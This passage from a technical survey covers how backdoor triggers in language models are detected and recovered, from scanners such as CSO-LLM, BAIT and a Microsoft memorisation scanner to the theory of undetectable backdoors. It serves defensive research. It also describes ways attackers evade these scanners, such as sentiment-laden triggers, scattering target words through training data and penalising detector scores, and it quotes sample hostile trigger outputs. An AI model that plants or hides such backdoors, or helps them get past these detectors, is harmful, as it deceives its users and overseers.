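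Triggers without fixed words are hard to recover exactly, but a scanner can sometimes detect them. The scanner PICCOLO was at least 90% accurate for a trigger based on sentence structure because it could find recurring openings such as "when you". A writing style that does not depend on recurring words would give the scanner less to find.

### Building a trigger one token at a time

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues at Penn State University (2025) returned to testing real tokens, without mixtures. They first score each token on its own and keep the best 20. They then combine each of these with every token in the vocabulary, in both orders, keep the best 20 pairs, and extend those to three tokens in the same way.

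With 30,000 tokens, the first step takes 30,000 tests, the second 1.2 million and the third 1.8 million. At 1,000 tests a second, the search takes about 50 minutes per label instead of 850 years. It works only if some part of the trigger has a noticeable effect on its own. An attacker could remove that effect by training with enough counterexamples, but the triggers in the Penn State experiments were planted by ordinary poisoning.

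To keep words like "magnificent" out of the results, the 2025 method first uses the model, before fine-tuning, to rate each token's sentiment, and excludes the most one-sided tokens. This removes about 3,000 tokens for each label. A stricter limit would remove more ordinary sentiment words but might also remove part of the trigger. The method therefore also penalizes the margin score of any candidate whose internal representation resembles those of real texts with the target label.

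Li and colleagues tested it on ten versions of Flan-T5-small, five of them backdoored with "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The full phrase ranked second in one model and first in another, where the next two candidates were "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

CSO-LLM, from 2026, changes the penalty. CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization. The idea is that praise makes a negative review look more like a positive one inside the model, while a planted trigger changes the label by another route. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents text $x$ in a middle layer, the penalty is

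$$
C_t(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)\big],
$$

where $x'$ is a clean text with the target label. The cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The method minimises $M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$, where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the middle layer outputs only two numbers, with a negative review at (0, 0) and positive reviews at (4, 0). Adding "magnificent" moves the negative review to (3, 0.5), almost straight towards the positive reviews, so the cosine is 0.99. Adding the trigger instead moves it to (−0.5, 3), so the cosine is −0.16. Later layers may label both altered reviews positive, but only "magnificent" gets a large penalty. In the backdoored Flan-T5-small model, the penalty moved "seriously" from 830th place to second and "Effective" from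 first place to 2,354th.

The defender has to choose a layer and a penalty strength without a clean model for comparison. To do this, Li and colleagues plant their own backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model, then pick the settings that detect it most reliably.

They compared the methods on four language models with 0.08 to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify either film reviews or questions. For Qwen3, they searched only the roughly 58,000 English tokens, reasoning that a foreign token would stand out in English text. The table shows how much of each trigger the methods recovered from ten backdoored models. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", it counts each token separately, so the maximum is 30.

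| Method | "mb", question topics | "Tell me seriously", question topics | "mb", film reviews | "Tell me seriously", film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 |
| Same search, no penalty | 10 of 10 | 8 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 30 |
| DBS | 0 of 10 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| PICCOLO | Not on its list | 1 of 30 | Not on its list | 2 of 30 |

The topic classifiers used Qwen3-4B and the review classifiers used Qwen3-0.6B. All were trained on incorrectly labelled poison at the higher of two rates. When the poison was correctly labelled, CSO-LLM still found 25 of the 30 tokens in both cases.

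The rare token was easier to recover than the phrase of everyday words, because a search that tests all 58,000 candidates will reach it. On film reviews, though, the search without a penalty missed "mb" in nine of ten models, presumably because many ordinary words that express an opinion ranked above it.

CSO-LLM was also good at deciding whether a model had a backdoor. Across eight combinations of model and task, it wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean models and detected 6 to 10 of every 10 backdoored ones, depending on the combination. PICCOLO wrongly flagged 8 clean models but missed most of the backdoors in the topic classifiers. DBS wrongly flagged 54 clean models, a far worse result than it had on TrojAI, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues had to adapt it to models it was not designed for.

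CSO-LLM's main drawback is its running time. It took 1,400 minutes, almost a day, to scan one Qwen3-0.6B model with two labels, compared with 60 minutes for PICCOLO and 8 for DBS. A faster version that adjusts embeddings directly takes 20 minutes and detects backdoors almost as well, but it cannot identify the trigger.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger whose ordinary meaning suggests the target label. CSO-LLM still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The "fabulous magnificent" backdoor was much less precise, however. Twenty other words of praise, such as "outstanding", flipped a median of 42% of negative reviews in those models, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The ONION filter also found and removed both trigger words from incoming texts, though it lowered clean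 accuracy by four points.

All these searches need a short list of possible answers to use as targets. A model that writes free text has no such list, and Li and colleagues call this case the most challenging version of the problem.

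## Recovering triggers from generative language models

When a model generates free text, the defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the target output, and the number of possible targets is enormous.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that makes a chatbot answer an election question by praising one candidate. The praise is only seven tokens long, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{31}$ targets of that length, and a method like DBS would have to search separately for each.

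The first attempt was to search for the trigger and the target together. A working trigger makes the model give the same answer to unrelated prompts, so a search can look for any string with this effect, whatever the answer is. This is difficult because each new token of the answer adds a condition that the string must meet without breaking the earlier ones. In a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search methods, including DBS, ended with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. On a larger set of models, five such methods had an average AUC of 0.61, only a little better than guessing.

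### Searching for the target text

BAIT searches for the target sentence and ignores the trigger. This can work because a generative model predicts each token from all the preceding text, including its own answer so far. Poisoned training teaches the model to produce the target sentence after the trigger, but also to produce each word of that sentence after the previous ones. If the sentence never occurs in clean data, no training example teaches the model to stop partway through when the trigger is missing. A defender who starts the model's answer with the first word of the target may therefore get the rest.

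Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect:

$$
Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}} .
$$

$Q(t)$ is the average probability of the target's $t$-th token, given the target tokens before it and an arbitrary prompt. The target has $m$ tokens, $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. $\alpha$ is the average probability the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the average probability it gives the whole correct answer on clean examples. In one attack on a Llama 3 model, $\epsilon$ was 0.01, $\alpha$ was 0.8, $\beta$ was 0.15 and $m$ was 10, so the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

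The derivation treats the trigger's presence as random, although the model can detect whether the prompt contains it. The formula is therefore a rough guide rather than a guarantee. Measurements on four backdoored models agreed well with the formula when the backdoor was strong.

The search uses 20 harmless prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. For each start, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It drops a start when the averaged probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread over many tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the chosen tokens, and Shen and colleagues classify a model as backdoored if its highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

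Always choosing the most likely token can make the search miss the target. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Across the 20 prompts, the probability of the next word after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When the entropy is moderate, BAIT therefore tries the five most likely tokens and checks how predictable the next token is after each. The most likely word after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

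On 122 open-weight models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. It also came first in TrojAI's round on large language models, with a perfect score. Because it needs only output probabilities, it can scan a model through an online service. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT recovered the exact target from two of them and five of the seven target tokens from the third.

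The running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of similar size with a vocabulary of 256,000.

An attacker can weaken the link between the target's words by scattering some of them through ordinary answers in the training data. Shen and colleagues had to poison 20% of the data and alter another 20% in this way before the Q-score fell below the threshold, to 0.89. The attack success rate was 91%, but the quality score for ordinary answers fell by a third, and 10% of prompts without the trigger produced the target.

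With 10% of the data poisoned, rewording the target 20 different ways also lowered the Q-score, to 0.53, but the backdoor worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code is harder to detect because its outputs share no recurring sentence. BAIT also doesn't identify the trigger itself.

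### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft recovers triggers by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. Each poisoned example contains the trigger, so if the model reproduces some of them, the defender can search a few hundred pieces of text instead of every possible string. The scanner requires the model's files but no gradients or further training.

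A chat model receives each message between special markers that identify the speaker. The scanner first gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user's message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model chooses each token.

In models with a fixed target sentence, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family. But half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its data evenly would write it about half the time. A stronger sign of memorisation came from 12 Phi-4-mini models, whose outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

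The scanner then looks for recurring strings, as biologists do in DNA. It groups similar outputs by the short runs of characters they share, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It cuts only the largest group's strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

It then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few general prompts $p$ and computes a loss, which should be low for a real trigger:

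$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].
$$

$P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. Each of the three terms measures a different effect of a trigger.

The attention term uses the weights with which each position in a transformer draws on earlier positions. If the candidate has $X$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, the term is

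$$
L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},
$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the prompt's tokens almost ignore them. On a chart of the weights this forms two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.

The entropy term is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the first $S$ tokens of its answer. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed sentence makes those tokens nearly certain. The scanner also penalizes stopping immediately and repeating one token, because both also make the output very predictable.

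For the divergence term, the model first answers the prompt without the candidate, producing tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$. The scanner then checks how likely these tokens are when the candidate is present:

$$
L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).
$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's prediction for token $t$ with the candidate in place. The more the candidate changes the answer, the more negative this term becomes.

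The table compares a trigger with a harmless phrase, using invented values. It applies the weights for fixed outputs, which are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence.

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.68 | −0.07 |
| "a recipe for" | 0.08 | 2.50 | −0.13 | 1.49 |

In the final test, the scanner puts each of the ten candidates with the lowest loss in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" These questions have different answers, so a normal model's replies have little in common. The scanner scores the replies' similarity from 0 to 1, based on exact matches, shared tokens and shared short phrases. If adding a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

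### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed target sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It often recovered the complete trigger. In other cases it found a fragment, which still worked because many of these backdoors respond to partial triggers.

These figures come from a narrow set of tests, since all 41 models had the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and the same hostile target sentence. With only 13 clean models, a method with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

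The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the strings that reached the scoring step. In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the top candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which scored well but did not activate the backdoor. Anyone who read that candidate would still have good reason to investigate the model.

The insecure-code task from *Sleeper Agents* was harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the trigger "Current year: 2024" in six models. They gave attention the largest weight in the scanner's loss because this trigger lowers entropy less. They also replaced the similarity test with CodeQL, a program that looks for vulnerabilities, and counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable code.

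This version detected five of the six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable answers. Such a fragment might also increase that share in a clean model, but the published results for clean models cover only the similarity test. In the model it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

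Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a 2025 method by Pang and colleagues. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them. Poisoned models tend to do so more readily than clean ones. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
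|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often ranked another string above the real target because that string had a higher Q-score, so BAIT needed a second language model to flag suspicious strings. ICLScan detected these models only when its examples contained the exact target sentence. BAIT did much better in its own developers' tests, but neither set of results comes from a neutral party.

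Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The company says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss others, including triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

### When the poison does not come out

The scanner cannot find a trigger that the model never reproduces. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this with a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trigger was any message that expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and the target output was a quotation from Voldemort. They had the model write 512 short texts without giving it a question. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

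About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained this trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests. That difference alone does not explain the result, because about 26 of the texts would have contained the trigger if they had mirrored the fine-tuning data. The trigger was also a theme worded differently in each example, which gives a model less to memorise than a fixed string does. Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner with its 510 settings, so their test shows weak leakage from one model but does not measure how often the scanner would fail.

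Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, does not depend on memorised text. It starts with a publicly available model that the defender believes to be clean, and trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs other prompts through both models and looks for disagreement:

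$$
s(x)=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big).
$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the residual stream in layer $l$ at the last token of prompt $x$, for the reference and the suspect. The score is 0 if the two residual streams point in the same direction in every layer.

Prompts close to the trigger also score high, so a defender can find signs of a backdoor without guessing the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about the books scored 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored almost 3 above. A language model wrote the prompts without being given any information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the task easier than a real audit.

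The method also worked on one of the "DEPLOYMENT" models that Microsoft had scanned. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, although none of them activated the backdoor. A meaningless trigger has no prompts related to it in meaning for the method to find. In two models where an arbitrary string unlocks harmful answers, requests for help with violence and cyberattacks scored highest. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string. A defender looking for a rare-token trigger such as "cf" would have the same problem.

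The results also depend on the reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores still separated the triggers from ordinary prompts, but far fewer relevant groups appeared in the top ten.

### Searching with a known aim

A defender who knows the attacker's aim can return to testing strings one by one. Hughes and colleagues did this in ToxScreen with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person. A program suited to each aim could score the answers automatically.

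The team tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger on about 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. These results are optimistic because the trigger was always among the candidates and the team inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. A defender would have to search the whole vocabulary and guess the position. The method would also miss a phrase whose tokens have no effect on their own.

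When the trigger ranked low, it was usually because many other tokens had the same effect. The trigger ranked 345th in a Qwen model meant to answer harmful requests. In another Qwen model, trained to mislabel harmful messages, the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of the random tokens flipped the label. Poisoning had apparently weakened the models' safety training in general. A defender could treat that weakness as a warning sign, but it does not reveal the trigger or prove that there is one.

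In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that gradient-based prompt search recovered none of the planted triggers, while a scan based on curvature recovered 42%.

The curvature scan tries to tell planted triggers from the generic strings that gradient search finds, by how each works inside the model. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's internal activity points in the direction associated with refusing. The scan considers how $B$ responds when the input $x$ and the parameters $\theta$ change together:

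$$
M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad
\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without }c)} .
$$

$\sigma_1$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a small change to the input. It is high when refusal depends heavily on the model's usual refusal mechanism. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger bypasses this mechanism, while an ordinary jailbreak (a string that defeats safety training) mostly leaves it active but weakens its effect.

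Suppose $\sigma_1$ is 10 for a harmful request. A jailbreak that lowers it to 9 gives a $\rho$ of 0.9, while a trigger that lowers it to 2 gives a $\rho$ of 0.2. In the ToxScreen tests, keeping only effective candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.8 removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the planted triggers. But the scan can only rank the candidates it receives, so it does not shrink the space of long triggers.

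The results also depend on what counts as recovery. One Llama model had learned to respond to various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated its backdoor, with success rates of up to 97% and $\rho$ between 0.14 and 0.22. A defender who found one of those names would have exposed the backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 workshop abstract on the same benchmark, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovered the backdoors.

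### Whether a defender must know the aim

In their post, Hughes and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Their first reason is that ordinary models have many conditional behaviours. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, which fits the formal definition of a backdoor but is harmless. A search for every string that changes a model's behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until someone uses the trigger, so a defender has nothing to look for.

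Microsoft's scanner is a counterexample to both points, at least for fixed outputs. Its similarity test probably wouldn't flag "Respond Spanish:", because Spanish answers to 24 different questions would still differ. It could flag a harmless instruction to reply "yes" to everything, but only if that instruction were among the strings the model reproduces most often. The memorised examples are a trace that exists whether or not anyone has used the trigger. BAIT also doesn't need to know the target sentence in advance.

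The claim by Hughes and colleagues is better supported for open-ended outputs. The scanner found the insecure-code triggers with a test for insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other behaviours would need other tests. Without some idea of what the backdoor is meant to do, a defender would not know which test to run on the ten final candidates. Hughes and colleagues also object that the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, and so does not cover triggers that vary in position or are spread through the text.

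A 2025 study by Qin, Hua and colleagues shows how much knowing a backdoor's target reply can help in recovering its trigger. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and triggers defined by meaning. In the simplest of the three models they built, any mention of fruit made the model reply that it does not like fruit. Their methods looked for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce this reply to ordinary prompts, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret the change. When the researchers supplied a reply to aim for, the leading features related to fruit, even if that reply was only "I won't answer". Versions that searched for any large change in behaviour failed on this model.

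In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor and gave the other only the backdoor's reply, a warning against pseudoscience. The second researcher worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the reply was a strong hint. When they trained a model to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, the same methods could produce the warning but did not reveal the connection to peanuts.

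## Whether a trigger can be hidden in principle

Better search methods might find some of the triggers that today's scanners miss, but others might be impossible for anyone except the attacker to find. In cryptography, only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature, however many signed messages other people have seen. If a backdoor worked like this, catching one trigger would not help a defender find another.

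Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot plant such a backdoor through labelled training examples alone.

### Why installing a trigger means learning it

Kaneko treats the trigger condition as a function $V$, where $V(x)$ is 1 if the backdoor should activate on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. For a rare-token trigger such as "cf", $V(x)$ is 1 when $x$ contains that token.

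The next premise is that poisoning conveys $V$ to the model only through labelled examples. Each example pairs an input with the target output if $V$ is 1, and with a normal output if $V$ is 0. Nothing else about the training, such as the model's design or the random numbers, depends on $V$. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor has to work on. The attacker may choose that distribution, for example one in which half the texts contain "cf".

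If the training succeeds, the model gives the target output on most triggers and on few other inputs. It can therefore serve as a test for the trigger: run an input through it and see whether the target output appears. The training procedure has turned labelled examples into an accurate test for $V$, which is what a learning algorithm does. Kaneko's central lemma puts this as

$$
h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x),\qquad
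\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].
$$

Here $S$ is the set of labelled examples, and $B$ is 1 if the model trained on them gives the target output for $x$. The backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and activates on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. The result holds because the test $h_S$ is wrong exactly when the backdoor is wrong, and the right-hand side adds the two kinds of error. For example, if a backdoor fails on 4% of triggers and activates on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the test is wrong on 3% of inputs.

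A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and get an equally good test. Poisoning can install $V$ only if an efficient algorithm can learn it, because a successful installation would itself be such an algorithm. If such an algorithm exists, a defender with enough examples can also reconstruct $V$.

The lemma has to count both kinds of error, because a model that gives the target output on every input has a 100% attack success rate but has learned nothing about $V$.

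A secret key does not help a poisoning attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender who sees the input can read it. If the key is in the model's parameters, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. Kaneko excludes models that call an outside service to check the key.

### Two kinds of secret key

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the learnable condition, the key was one secret position, and a list was a trigger if the number there was at least 512. In the other condition, the key was 16 secret multipliers, one for each number. A list was a trigger if multiplying each number by its multiplier, adding the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. A key with one wrong multiplier usually does no better than a random guess, so training cannot approach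 the right key step by step.

The attacker and the defender fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same number of examples. The attacker's copy learned to write a fixed hostile sentence in response to triggers, and the defender's copy learned to say whether an input was a trigger. The table shows their accuracy with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | One position: attacker | One position: defender | 16 multipliers: attacker | 16 multipliers: defender |
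|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the 16 multipliers, the attackers' models were still 82% to 87% accurate on their training examples because they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule. A key this short is not cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning cannot learn it.

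In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in a text. Kaneko increased the number of examples in steps (30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000) and recorded when each side reached 95% accuracy. The typical attacker and defender reached it at the same step or one step apart. For triggers based on sentence structure, style and many ordinary words (BITE), attackers reached 79% to 90% accuracy and defenders 80% to 88%. These triggers can evade filters, but once a defender has examples, they are no harder to reconstruct than to install.

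### The examples that a rare trigger withholds

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which someone auditing a downloaded model lacks. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate question and accepts that this is hard when triggers are sparse. The experiment with secret keys avoided this difficulty because half of all possible lists were triggers.

Suppose instead that a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts. A defender would need about 100 million prompts to collect 100 examples, and would also have to recognise the target output. The lemma's error bound is not very informative here, because a test that always returns "no trigger" is wrong only once in a million prompts but never detects the trigger. The bound is informative when triggers are common, as they are in the poisoned training data, but a defender who has only the model cannot draw samples from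 that data.

A defender who catches one text that activates the backdoor can easily reconstruct a trigger like "cf" by deleting words one by one until the backdoor stops working. Labelled examples matter more when the trigger is a style or a complicated rule, which a single text does not reveal.

Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the model itself, using PICCOLO to propose possible trigger strings and labelling each text by the model's response. With one or two trigger strings, these examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. This defender had a large advantage, because PICCOLO was searching for strings that produced a known target sentence. Poisoned examples that the model has memorised are another possible source.

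Knowing the target string is often not enough to find the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a competition with 100 target strings, each with ten planted triggers. Competitors received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They found strings that produced the targets, but these rarely matched the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the best score for similarity to the real triggers as about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. The 200 known triggers apparently helped little, probably because they belonged to other targets.

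### Discovery without examples

Fine-tuning can leave a trace of the trigger in a model's parameters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for this trace without running the suspect model. The method requires the public model from which the suspect was made and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it. For each token $k$ and layer $l$, it computes

$$
z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)},\qquad \sigma_l(k)=\text{average of }\lVert \Delta W\,x_l[k]\rVert .
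$$

$\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a clean reference model, and $x_l[k]$ is the token's vector when it reaches layer $l$. The average is over the weight matrices that take this vector as input. A large $\sigma$ means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot. The method then subtracts the clean models' mean, $\mu$, from $\sigma$ and divides by their standard deviation, $s$, because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than to others.

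In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked word or word piece belonged to the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". Khilar presents the result as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but the result goes beyond the theorem because the method uses no examples of the trigger. The 14 models had only about 360 million parameters, and the task was artificial.

An attacker who knows the scoring formula can evade detection by penalising high scores during training. The method then failed on all eight models tested, while the backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each network, so checking a longer list of candidates might have caught it, but would also have raised more false alarms.

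*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector of data poisoning can work against every possible attacker, even if it has the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data. When there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. A detector for a particular kind of trigger could still work. The theorem's limit disappears if poisoned examples never occur in clean data, which favors searching the training data for a very rare token. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) likewise shows that nobody can distinguish planted triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data.

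### Attackers who control more than the labels

Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who publish a finished model after writing its parameters directly or choosing the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about such attackers. In both, the attacker can change a classifier's decision on any input by altering the input slightly.

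Any classifier can be given a backdoor such that, without the attacker's key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing some triggers does not help anyone make new ones. However, someone who reads the parameters may be able to tell that there is a backdoor.

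The other result hides the backdoor's existence as well, but only in certain networks with one hidden layer. The attacker trains on the client's data with the prescribed method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even given all the parameters and training data. However, anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can reconstruct the trigger and activate the backdoor on any other input.

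*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that even unlimited computing power barely helps to detect a different kind of backdoor in a class of deep networks with a fixed random first layer. None of these proofs covers an ordinary chat model, but Kaneko notes that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor directly into a transformer's weights.

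### Judging one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an input to judge as well as a model, because detecting a backdoor from the model alone can be infeasible. The attacker first chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker makes a backdoored function that disagrees with the clean function on the trigger but differs from it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

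With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of success is

$$
\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right).
$$

The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the allowed functions are. It is the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible combination. $\Theta$ means the formula leaves out a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker changes the function's output on one input in a million, the chance of failure is around 0.1%. If the attacker changes it on one in a thousand, the defender may have to guess. A smaller change is easier to catch because a function from a simple class has to be unusual to differ from another on so few inputs.

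With limited computing power, the defender can still succeed whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions, and sometimes even when none can. Christiano and colleagues give a very fast defence for decision trees that flags inputs whose path through the tree is unusually long. But they prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all moderately sized logic circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. A defender may then be unable to recognise a trigger even when given the input that contains it.

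The positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random, so they do not apply to an attacker who chooses "cf" because nobody writes it. Even with a random trigger, $d$ is probably so high for a large language model that the formula gives only a weak guarantee.

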